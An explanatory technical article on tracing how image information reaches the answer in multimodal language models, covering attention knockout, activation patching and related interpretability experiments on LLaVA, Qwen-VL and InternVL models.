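# Tracing how image information reaches the answer in multimodal language models: attention knockout, activation patching and visual-token removal

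## How an image enters a language model and what a trace tries to establish

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input along with text. For example, a user gives it a photograph and types "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and the model answers "Wood". To produce that answer, the model performs dozens of layers of arithmetic on vectors thousands of numbers long, and nobody can tell from looking at the vectors which of them carried the fact that the door is wooden.

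To trace image information, a researcher blocks, overwrites or deletes part of the computation, runs the model again and measures what happens to the answer. The researcher aims to show that the answer depended on image information passing through a particular place in the model, at a particular layer. This causal claim is stronger than the claim that the information was present there. The door question comes from GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used GQA in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* to follow image information through four models of the LLaVA family.

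### From pixels to visual tokens

Most current models have three parts: an image encoder, a projector (also called a connector or adapter) and a language model. *RI-Prune* (2026), which proposes a way to delete surplus image input, calls this layout typical and gives Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision as examples. Much of the tracing literature studies an older, simpler model, LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from CLIP's image encoder, a two-layer projector and the language model Vicuna.

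The CLIP encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel picture into a grid of 24 × 24 patches. It was trained to give similar vectors to matching pictures and captions, so its output for each patch already reflects what the picture shows as well as its colours and edges. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so the vector for a patch of door may also hold information about the wall beside it.

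How far information spreads in this way is unsettled. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced the vectors covering one small object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of 576, with an average vector. The object's name disappeared in 72% of the cases where LLaVA-1.5 had included it in its description. Replacing a few unusually large background vectors, which earlier researchers suspected of storing a summary of the whole image, removed the name in only 5%. The pictures were simple and had few objects, which may have made the result clearer. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) found that the vectors with the strongest effect on the answer often lie outside the region the question is about, so it is unsafe to assume that a vector represents only its own patch.

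The projector then converts each patch vector to the size of the language model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), this was a single matrix multiplication. The results are the visual tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 has 576 of them for every image. InternVL3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one, which leaves 256 tokens for a single view, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The token on a door handle, for example, therefore covers a different piece of the photograph in each model.

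The language model receives the image and text as one sequence, usually with a system instruction first, then the visual tokens, then the question. The question positions are those that hold the question's words and word pieces. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final position in the input, called the last position. In LLaVA's format, the last position belongs to a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it holds no word of the question.

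### What one layer does

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists them. After each layer the model holds one vector per position, the hidden state. Leaving out some normalisation steps, every layer updates the hidden state at a position by addition:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the output of the layer's attention module and fₗ is the output of its feed-forward block. The feed-forward block passes the vector at one position through two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. It applies the same weights at every position, and its input at the "door" position contains information from neighbouring positions only if attention has already put it there.

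Attention does the mixing. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its hidden state. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j determines a weight αᵢⱼ, and the weights for position i add up to 1. Apart from a final matrix multiplication, the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

A layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and it adds up their results. In the update, aᵢ is the only term that contains information from another position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) built their method on this fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. If information from one position matters at another, attention must have carried it there. To produce the word "Wood", the model's output matrix turns the last position's hidden state after the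 final layer into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The photograph can influence that hidden state only through attention, in one or more layers, so researchers have a finite set of connections to test.

The causal mask further restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions. Before the model turns attention scores into weights, it adds minus infinity to every score between a position and a later one, which makes those weights zero.

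### Two routes to the answer

Since the image precedes the question, information can pass from the visual tokens to the question positions but not back. For a given photograph and system instruction, the hidden states at the visual tokens in each layer are therefore the same whether the user asks about the door or the number of windows. If the question mentions the door, the model can only use that to pick out the door at the question positions or after them.

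That leaves two routes by which image information can reach the last position. On the direct route, the last position attends to the visual tokens that cover the door and takes the information about wood from them. To give the door patches more weight than the carpet patches, it must already hold information from the question about what is being asked. On the text-mediated route, the position that holds "door" attends to the door patches in an earlier layer and adds their information to its own hidden state. Some layers later, the last position attends to "door", or to "wood", one of the two answers offered, and gets the image information there, so it doesn't need to attend to the visual tokens itself.

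A model can use both routes for the same question, and information can pass through several question positions on the way, because later words attend to earlier ones. The template words between the question and the last position can also relay it, and each study needs a rule for how to count them.

The route that image information takes to the answer determines whether a system can delete the visual tokens partway through without harming the answer. With the text-mediated route, it could delete all 576 once the transfer to the question is complete and still answer correctly, whereas with the direct route the same deletion would remove image information the model still needs. Early evidence supported both routes. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues concluded that image information in LLaVA models first enters the question positions and reaches the last position from there. Neo and colleagues gave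 a LLaVA model the simpler task of identifying objects and found that the last position takes object information directly from the visual tokens in the middle and late layers.

Some models drop the one-way attention rule. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a small model with no causal mask over the image and the prompt, so visual tokens can "lookahead" at the task. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), a robot-control model built on Qwen3-VL, also lets camera images and instructions attend to each other. In such models, information can also pass from the question into the visual tokens and on to the answer, and a trace that assumes one-way flow would miss this path.

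### Why nobody can simply read the answer off

A word enters the language model as a row from a fixed lookup table, so its vector can be traced back to the word. A visual token comes from the projector, which can produce any vector, and training optimizes that vector only for its usefulness to later layers. Neo and colleagues note that these vectors have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary. For example, the tokens on a picture of a car do not decode to "car".

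Later work has qualified this but not overturned it. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of matching visual tokens to words, across 15 models and all the layers studied. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best matches fitted the image patch. Comparing visual tokens with the input word vectors gave a fitting word for 32% of them. The logit lens, which uses the model's own output matrix to decode a hidden state from a middle layer into vocabulary words, did so for 24%. The paper's own method, which compares visual tokens with the hidden states that the language model forms for words inside full captions, did so for 68%.

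Even as they enter the language model, visual tokens resemble words in context more than isolated words. Their closest matches tend to come from the model's middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. The choice of lens can also mislead. On a patch of printed text, the caption method returned "couch" but the logit lens returned "potato", which was a likely next word rather than the content of the patch. In two larger off-the-shelf models, the share of readable tokens fell to about a third. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether these descriptions affect the model's answer, so a token that decodes to "wooden" may not have contributed to the answer "Wood".

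Attention weights can be drawn over the photograph as a heat map, but a large weight does not always mean a large contribution. In the sum above, each position contributes αᵢⱼ times vⱼ, so a large weight on a value close to zero adds almost nothing. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed that in LLaVA-1.5 the same few visual tokens, mostly background, receive heavy attention whichever word is attending. Performance hardly changed when they blocked the text from attending to these tokens, but dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random visual tokens. They call the heavily weighted tokens visual attention sinks, after a similar pattern in text models, where the first token and punctuation receive large weights.

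In a larger check, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models. In the four that had strong sinks and let every layer attend to the whole input, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output. The researchers then edited the keys of the sink tokens so that they no longer attracted weight. Accuracy moved by at most three points, but the heat map changed drastically. The most-attended visual token had never been on the object in question, but after the edit it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

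The exception was Gemma-4, whose output changed when its image sinks were removed. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, and its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. A token that is bright on an attention heat map may therefore affect the output in one model but not in another, and only an intervention can distinguish the two cases. Measuring the contribution αᵢⱼvⱼ is better than measuring the attention weight alone, but later layers can still cancel what attention has added or leave it unused.

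### Where the interventions come from

Both main methods began in text-only models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which many researchers now call activation patching. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They ran each prompt three times: normally, with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's name, and with the same noise but one hidden state restored to its value from the normal run. If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state is causally important. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

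Meng and colleagues took this and further tests as evidence that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. Their method applies to other models more widely than their finding does. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more at that position than the feed-forward blocks do. Many current multimodal models contain a Qwen language model, so knowing which layers matter in one model family is a poor guide to which matter in another.

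Causal tracing locates states that can restore an answer. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find out when information moves. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, they blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions in a window of neighbouring layers, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%, which suggests that the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject. The image studies use the same design and share its limitation. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a knockout measures how far the answer degrades without a path, which does not show that the model uses the path in an ordinary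 run.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a tool to apply causal tracing to images in BLIP, an earlier model that answers questions about pictures. They added noise to the image vectors, restored one state at a time, and found that restoring states before the final layers had little effect. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, disputed the interpretation of this result. When they added noise to the image, they too found that only the last layers mattered, but when they swapped in a real photograph that differed in one respect, a goat instead of a puppy, they found that the middle layers mattered. They also objected that the earlier study had not examined the layers where BLIP combines image and text.

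That objection applies to a whole class of models. In BLIP, separate cross-attention layers bring in the image, with queries from the text and keys and values from the image encoder, so the image never joins the text sequence. Llama-3.2-Vision also uses such layers, spaced evenly through the language model, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows. Both routes still exist in altered form, since the last position can take image information through its own cross-attention or from question positions that did so earlier. But the text sequence contains no visual tokens to block, patch or delete, so a researcher has to act on the cross-attention layers instead. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports such a test on the 90-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision. The model scored 103.5% of its normal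 average on a set of benchmarks with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 switched on, and 39.5% with only those outside that range switched on.

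## Setting up and running an attention knockout

In an attention knockout, a researcher blocks some positions from attending to others in chosen layers and measures how the answer changes. For the door question, the researcher picks a connection that might carry the image information, such as the one from the door patches to the word "door", removes it, and checks whether the model still answers "Wood". The change to the model takes a few lines of code. Most mistakes come from the choice of questions, positions and layers, or from misinterpreting a drop in the answer's probability.

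### Choosing questions that can show an effect

A knockout measures how much the model's performance drops, so it should be run on questions the model already answers correctly. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues kept only GQA questions that the model under test answered correctly. They started with question types on which LLaVA-1.5-13B scored above 80% and sampled up to 1,000 correctly answered questions from each of six types, for a total of 5,525.

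The model must also need the image to answer the question. A language model can guess that a door is made of wood without seeing it, so researchers run each question again with a black picture in place of the photograph. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on pictures of coloured shapes with four possible answers fell from 100% to about 25%, which is chance level. On questions about pairs of objects in everyday photographs from the COCO collection, it scored 76.8% with the image and 36.6% without it. Questions the model gets right without the image, by luck or because the answer is guessable, dilute the measured effect of a knockout, so it is best to drop them individually.

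The same check also identifies questions that are too hard for the model. On questions about the positions of two shapes, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 28.5% with the image and 24.8% without it, so a knockout that removed all the image information could lower its score by only about four points.

If a knockout is tested only on questions the model already answers correctly, accuracy cannot rise, so the test misses cases where the knockout helps. When *Pathways* blocked the last position from attending to the visual tokens, InternVL3.5-4B gained 13.6 points on one set of questions about object location. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant extra images mislead a model, counts both the wrong answers that a knockout corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong.

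### Marking the positions

Next, the researcher sorts every position in the input into groups. For LLaVA-1.5 and the door question, these are the 576 visual tokens, the question positions, the last position and everything else: the system instruction, the markers that open and close each turn, line breaks, and any fixed phrase such as "Answer with a single word". Positions in this fourth group that come after the image can relay image information to the last position, but they are easy to forget because their text isn't about doors.

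Studies differ in how they treat these remaining tokens. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, puts the system prompt and special tokens in their own group. *Pathways* leaves them out of both the image and text groups and never blocks them, which may explain an odd result. Stopping the question positions from attending to the visual tokens in every layer lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on spatial relations in photographs by 34.9 points, while stopping the last position from attending to the question positions lowered it by only 1.5. If the last position got its image information from the question positions, the second block should also have caused a large drop. The researchers suggest that the information may have passed through the special tokens, although the last position may instead have switched to attending to the visual tokens directly.

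*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same kind of leak for information about the question. In the early layers, attention copies the question's content into the punctuation and closing words that follow it, such as "Answer Yes or No:". If only the last position is blocked from attending to the question, it can still get that content from these later tokens, so the knockout measures only how much the last position gains from attending to the question directly. The researchers also tried blocking this indirect route, but the results were less clean and served only as supporting evidence.

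A large gap between two blocks on the same route is therefore a reason to suspect a leak. Rerunning the test with the template positions added to the blocked group would show whether the gap closes. The gap is not always large. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to locate a single shape, the two blocks lowered its score by similar amounts, 49.5 and 47.2 points.

### Writing the mask

The attention weights come from the scores through the softmax function, with a mask M added first:

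αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Mᵢⱼ)

Here i is the attending position (the row), j is the position it attends to (the column), and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so a score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero. If T is the set of attending positions and S is the set of positions to hide from them, the knockout mask is:

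Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if j > i, or if i is in T and j is in S; otherwise 0

The condition j > i is the ordinary causal mask. To stop the question from taking up image information, we set T to the question positions and S to the visual tokens.

The row and column indices in a knockout mask are easy to swap. Papers name a path by the direction in which information moves, so "image → question" means that question tokens attend to image tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues define their causal mask with the attending position as the row, but write their knockout condition with the source of the information as the row. Taken literally, their formula blocks image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already forbids. Code written from it would change nothing, and the lack of effect would look like evidence that no image information reaches the question. The large drops in their paper suggest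 that their own code blocked the right entries.

*Pathways* also lists the source first, while *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) and *Back to the Question* list the attending position first. The simplest safeguard is to print the question's attention weights on the visual tokens, which should be above zero in the normal run and exactly zero in the blocked layers of the knockout run.

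The run itself then has four steps:

1. Run the model normally. Record its answer and p₁, the probability of the answer's first word piece.
2. Add the mask in the chosen layers, in every attention head.
3. Run the model again on the same input. Record p₂, the new probability of the same word piece, and the answer the model now gives.
4. Move to the next set of layers and repeat, then average over the questions.

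With 5,525 questions and 40 layers to centre the block on, this comes to 221,000 runs for each connection in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

### What happens to the remaining weights

Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.5 to a visual token and 0.3 and 0.2 to two text positions. After the knockout, the visual token's weight is 0. The weights must still add up to 1, so softmax raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

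Suppose each value is a single number, 4 for the visual token and 1 and 2 for the text positions. The normal output is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.7, of which the text contributes 0.7. Removing only the image's contribution would leave 0.7, but the knockout gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 because it also doubles the text's contribution.

If the blocked positions held a total attention weight of β, blocking them multiplies every remaining weight by 1 / (1 − β). This increases the weights by about 5% at β = 0.05 and makes them ten times as large at β = 0.9. Because β differs between heads, the same mask can change some heads much more than others. Setting the blocked weights to zero after the softmax avoids this amplification, but the remaining weights then add up to less than 1, which never happened during training.

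A changed answer can therefore come from the missing image information or from the amplified text. Some evidence suggests that amplification alone does little harm, at least in LLaVA-1.5. When Kang and colleagues blocked the visual attention sinks, they removed large weights but little content, and performance hardly changed.

### Choosing the layers and heads

Blocking a single layer locates an effect most precisely, but it often blocks too little. If neighbouring layers can carry the same information, what is blocked in layer 15 may get through in layer 16. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 neighbouring layers on questions like the door question. When they blocked the last position from attending to the question, the probability of the answer fell by at most about 2% with one layer, roughly 25% with seven and roughly 60% with fifteen. Testing only single layers could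 have led someone to dismiss a connection that the model depends on. The standard control is to test several window sizes. A nearly flat curve that deepens as the window widens indicates that the narrower window blocked too little.

A wide window makes it harder to tell which layers matter. In the same experiments, blocking question tokens from attending to image tokens produced two separate drops, which merged into one as the window grew. The main results use a window of nine layers, almost a quarter of the model, so a drop plotted at layer 10 may come from anywhere between layers 6 and 14. Near the first and last layers, part of the window falls outside the model, so the mask covers fewer layers.

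*Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a window of three layers to study how models follow an instruction to trust either the image or a text that contradicts it. Other window sizes gave different numbers but the same pattern.

Even a wide sliding window leaves the connection open in the layers before and after it. If information can pass either early or late, blocking any single window may cause only a small drop even though the answer depends on the connection. Blocking the connection at every layer, as *Pathways* does, avoids this problem but doesn't show which layers the information passes through.

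Kaduri and colleagues block the connection from layer l to the end of the model and vary l. If the answer survives a block from layer 40 onward but not one from layer 20 onward, the connection mattered somewhere between those layers. They also ran the reverse test on InternVL2-76B, keeping the connection open only in layers 20 to 40 to check whether that was enough for the model to describe the image.

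Most studies block all heads at once, since nobody knows beforehand which ones carry the information. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly they favoured the source named in the instruction, then set the output of the top 40, about 5% of all heads, to zero at the instruction positions. When the instruction was to trust the text, the share of cases in which the model followed it dropped by around 60%. Zeroing 40 random heads had little effect. Unlike a knockout mask, this method removes everything a head contributes at those positions, including information from other text.

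### Blocking the question or the answer

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and stores the keys and values of every position in every layer. It then generates the answer one token at a time, with each new position attending to the stored keys and values. A block that starts during generation can't remove the image information that the question positions already received during prefill. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from all generated tokens to the visual tokens in every layer, InternVL2-76B could still name the main objects in a picture, using the keys and values stored for the words "describe the image".

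The model predicts a one-word answer from the last position of the prompt, which it computes during prefill, so a mask that acts only on generated words cannot affect "Wood". Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, therefore treat the marker that opens the model's turn as part of the answer, and block the question and the answer separately. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted objects and gave only the final number, blocking the question positions from the image lowered accuracy unless the block began late in the model. Blocking the turn marker or the generated words did not lower accuracy, whichever layer the block began at.

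An experiment that measures what a block on the answer adds to a block on the question needs a baseline that already includes the block on the question. Otherwise, the loss would combine the effects of both blocks. Osaka and colleagues match their baselines this way.

In a conversation, text from earlier turns can also hold image information. In Osaka and colleagues' follow-up questions, the image belongs to an earlier turn, which the model processes with full access to the visual tokens. Blocking attention from the new question to those tokens doesn't remove the information that earlier text positions already took from them. If the model still answers correctly, it may have used that information.

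### Measuring the change

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues use the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100

If the probability of "Wood" falls from 0.80 to 0.56, the relative change is −30%. The paper measures this change for the first word piece of the answer, and reports similar results for the final piece when an answer has several. The scale is uneven: a fall stops at −100%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 counts as +300%. A few large rises can therefore hide many falls in an average.

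Accuracy measures how often the model's answer is correct. It can stay the same even when the probability of the correct answer changes a lot. If the correct answer is "Wood" and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a relative change of −33%, the model still answers "Wood". If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.48 and "Metal" becomes more likely, the relative change is only −6%, but the answer is now wrong. It is therefore useful to report probability to detect weak effects and accuracy to show whether they matter to a user.

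Accuracy and the correct answer's probability can also diverge because of how a study reads the answer. *Pathways* reports an extreme case from a patching experiment, though a knockout could produce the same result. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B a noise image and inserted the question's hidden states from a normal run. When asked where a shape was, the model ranked "center" first in 399 of 400 cases, although "center" was not one of the four accepted answers. The correct answer recovered almost none of its probability. But when the researchers ranked only the accepted answers, the correct one always came first, so accuracy was 100%.

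*Instruction Anchor* compares only the two competing answers, the one that the instruction calls for and the one that it rules out. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, both before the knockout (P) and after it (P′), and computes:

I = sign[P′(a) − P(a)] × KL(P ‖ P′)

Here a is the answer that the instruction calls for, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A negative score means that the knockout moved the model towards the wrong source. The measure ignores probability that shifts to irrelevant words, so it misses some kinds of damage. If a knockout halves the probabilities of both answers, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, and the rest goes to irrelevant words, the score is zero even though the relative change is −50%.

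Free descriptions need another approach, because two good descriptions of a photograph rarely share the same words. Kaduri and colleagues had GPT-4 list the objects in the normal description and in the description under knockout, and match the two lists. Precision is the share of objects in the new description that also appeared in the normal one. Recall is the share of the original objects that survived. F1 combines them:

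F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one knockout on a photograph of a cat in a bathroom sink, the model still identified the cat and the sink but no longer identified the tap, the toothpaste or three other objects. Precision was 2/2, recall was 2/7 and F1 was 0.44.

In a check on 20 images, the GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority on whether a description mentioned an object in 95.7% of cases, while the human raters agreed with one another in 92.2%. However, scores reach only about 0.8 even when a knockout hardly affects the description, because it is often ambiguous what counts as an object, so 0.8 is the practical ceiling. The scores also use the model's own normal description as the reference, and that description may contain mistakes. GPT-4 was told to ignore colours and other attributes, so a description that changed a wooden door to a metal one could still score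 1.

On any measure, the average change can be zero even when individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The average also depends on the sample. Osaka and colleagues point out that when no answer changes among n independent examples, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is 3.6% for 100 images.

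### Telling lost information from a broken model

A knockout puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. In the clearest example, Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from the positions of "describe the image" to the visual tokens in every layer, and F1 fell to zero. They concluded that these positions hold a compressed version of the image that the model needs in order to respond, though the unfamiliar state could also explain the drop.

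Another possible explanation is that the blocked text positions resembled those of a conversation without an image, and so triggered a refusal. The model apologised that it had no access to the image, or repeated "I'm sorry" over and over, even though every word it generated could still attend to the visual tokens. F1 would be zero under either explanation.

*Pathways* cut a similar connection in Qwen3-VL-4B and found no change in accuracy at naming a single shape. The task was much easier, and the researchers ranked only the accepted answers, so a refusal would not have counted as an error. This ranking is a good test when a blocked model starts to refuse, because the information got through if the correct answer still ranks first.

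Caption scores have the same weakness as F1. In *Instruction Anchor*, blocking the instruction from the image in just three layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut METEOR, which compares a caption with human-written ones, from 20.0 to 2.3. With a score that low, the model could be describing the wrong things or no longer writing captions at all, so researchers should read a sample of the outputs before interpreting the number. Osaka and colleagues did this and found that some blocked runs kept answering "0". They treated this as a recurring type of failure and did not use the resulting loss to estimate how much information the model had kept.

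Comparison runs can separate these explanations. One such run blocks an equal number of random connections from the same positions in the same layers. Ideally, the random connections also carry a similar total weight, since amplification depends on the weight removed. If blocking them hurts performance just as much, the original result is weak evidence about image information.

A more targeted version blocks a connection that differs from the suspected one only in content. To test whether instruction positions matter only because they are close to the answer, Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the words that told the model which source to trust with nearby words that told it how to format the answer. Blocking image information from reaching the source words did substantial damage, while blocking it from reaching the format words did almost none. The result held when they swapped the order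 of the two instructions.

Accuracy without the image is the floor for a knockout. LLaVA-1.5-7B named single shapes with 100% accuracy when it had the image and 24.5% when it didn't. Blocking the question positions from the visual tokens lowered accuracy to the same 24.5%, so the knockout removed everything that the image had contributed. When Qwen3-VL-4B judged the positions of two shapes, the same block lowered accuracy by 10.5 of the 75 points that the image contributed, or 14%. The information behind the other 86% either already took a different path in the normal run or switched to a backup path under the block, and a knockout alone can't distinguish these two cases.

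The normal run and the knockout also need the same technical settings. Osaka and colleagues found that the batch size and how the software split up the prompt changed some long answers even without a knockout. On the same 50 images, the same block lowered the score by 24 points under one setting and 28 under another.

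## Finding the layers where image information enters the question

Researchers can find the layers where image information enters the question by blocking attention from the question positions to the visual tokens in one group of layers at a time and comparing how much each block lowers the probability of the original answer. If a block on layers 6 to 14 makes "Wood" much less likely and a block on layers 26 to 34 changes nothing, the answer depends on a transfer in or near the first group. This transfer happens mostly in the first half of the language model in the LLaVA-1.5 models and later in several newer models.

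### Two drops in LLaVA-1.5-13B

Later studies usually compare their results with those of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, who tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on six types of GQA question. Three types offer two options and ask about an attribute, a category (which of two pieces of furniture is striated) or a relation (whether the door is to the left or right of the bed). The other three ask what two objects have in common, whether the picture shows any men or women running, and where in the picture an object is. The language model has 40 layers, and each knockout blocked attention in nine of them.

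Blocking attention from the question to the image lowered the probability of the answer at two depths in the model. The probability fell by about 60% on average when the block was centred on layers 0 to 4. A block centred near layer 10 caused a second, smaller drop, which averaged about 21% for the two-option and location questions and was smaller still for the comparison and logic questions. The drops varied in size across the six question types but occurred in the same layers.

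The nine-layer blocks centred on layers 4 and 10 overlap, so the experiment can't show exactly where one transfer ends and the other begins.

GQA marks the objects in each picture with boxes, so Zhang, Yadav and colleagues could split the visual tokens into patches that overlap an object named in the question and all other patches. They then blocked the question tokens from attending to each group separately. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole picture and then details of the objects the question mentions.

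The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. The named objects usually cover a small part of the picture, so blocking the other patches removes many more connections and probably more attention weight. The researchers don't report a comparison with equally many random patches. Background vectors may also contain information about the object, because the image encoder has already mixed the patches. The researchers ruled out one explanation of this kind by leaving out the few patches (3.3 of the 576 on average) with unusually large vectors, which may store a summary of the image. They got the same two drops.

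Another test, which did not rely on the model's answer, confirmed that the image changes the question's hidden states in these layers. For the attribute questions, the researchers decoded the final hidden state at each question position into its ten most likely words, with and without a block. The overlap between the two sets of words fell sharply when the block covered the lower layers.

The second transfer goes to particular words. In attribute and category questions, the correct option receives much more image information than the wrong one. For example, if the options are "wood" and "metal" and the answer is wood, most of the information that reaches the options goes to "wood". In relation questions, most of the information goes to words other than the options, probably because of word order. In "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", the options come before "bed", and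 the causal mask prevents them from receiving information from later words. A researcher who blocks image information from reaching only the options could therefore find a large effect for attribute and category questions and almost none for relation questions.

### From the question to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues then blocked the last position from attending to the question. The probability of the answer fell for all six question types, by up to about 30% for the attribute questions, and the drop occurred mainly when they blocked attention in the middle layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had little effect, though the probability fell slightly for the location questions. This is their evidence for the text-mediated route, but Neo and colleagues' results on object naming call that route into question.

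For attribute and category questions, the last position gets most of the information it uses from the two options. Blocking its attention to the correct option lowered the probability of the correct answer, while blocking its attention to the wrong option raised it, because the competing answer was no longer available. The options first take in information from the rest of the question in the lower layers, so by the middle of the model "wood" can carry information about both the question and the door's appearance.

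The researchers applied the logit lens to the last position after every layer to see when the answer appears. The probability of the lowercase answer, "wood", stayed near zero in the early layers, then rose sharply around the middle of the model to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. By then, image information had just finished flowing into the question positions, and information from the question was still flowing to the last position. After layer 20, the probability shifted from the lowercase form to the capitalised form, "Wood".

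The logit lens detects an answer only once the output matrix can decode it. The information may already be at the last position in another form, so it arrives no later than the layer where the sharp rise occurs. The change from lowercase to uppercase depends on the model. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B showed no lowercase stage, perhaps because it produces a line break before its answer, which makes a capital letter the natural continuation.

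The movement of information from the question to the last position in the middle layers may come from the language model's original training on text. When the researchers replaced each picture with detailed captions and gave them to Vicuna, the text-only model inside LLaVA, information again moved from the question to the last position mainly in the middle layers. However, information also reached the last position directly from the captions in the lower layers, whereas in LLaVA almost none reached it directly from the image. Captions and visual tokens therefore follow different paths, even through nearly the same language model.

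The order of events was the same for two more sets of questions that require outside knowledge, and for three other LLaVA models, with some differences. The first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B showed only one drop. The researchers still identify two stages in that model because the other patches mattered more in the lower layers and the object patches in the layers just after them, but this is weaker evidence than two separate drops.

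*ViCA* (2026) tests whether attention to the image in a few layers is enough. It found that this attention changed the text's hidden states most in layers 0–1, 7–11 and 14. Allowing text to attend to the image only in those eight layers lowered performance on nine benchmarks by 6.5%. Blocking this attention only in those eight layers lowered performance by 37.0%, and blocking it in every layer by 53.8%. The very early group and the later group resemble the two drops in LLaVA-1.5-13B.

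### Describing a whole picture

Unlike the GQA questions, which indicate what to look for, the prompt that Kaduri and colleagues used, "describe the image", names no object. They gave it to InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, with 80 random photographs from COCO, and compared the objects in the descriptions it produced with and without blocking.

The first experiment blocked the generated words from attending to the visual tokens in every layer, so that image information could reach the description only through the prompt. The average F1 was 0.4. The model usually kept the main subject but omitted or invented details. In a photograph of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel, it mentioned a pigeon but left out the bagel and a plastic spoon. It described a marine in uniform and a white cap as a person in a dark outfit and a black cap.

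Blocking the connection from layer 40 to the end of the model hardly changed the description. The score fell steeply as the researchers moved the start of the block back to layer 20. When they left the connection open only in layers 20 to 40, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, which is about as high as this measure goes. This held even when neither the prompt nor the generated words could attend to the image in any other layer.

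This is stronger evidence than a sliding window provides, because it shows that a quarter of the layers is enough for the model to name the same objects. A drop under a sliding block shows only that the model does worse without certain layers. The score ignores colours and other attributes, so the experiment does not show that the model would get those right. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20, about half the model. Kaduri and colleagues suspect that the smaller model needs a larger share of its layers because it has fewer parameters.

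When the researchers stopped only the prompt from attending to the image, F1 fell to zero because the model refused or apologised instead of describing the picture. The generated words could still attend to every visual token, so losing only the prompt's summary of the picture would more likely have led to a poor description than to none. In normal runs, the generated words also seem to get details directly from the image. When the model named an object that the prompt alone could not supply, its attention in the middle layers peaked on or right next to that object in almost 73% of cases.

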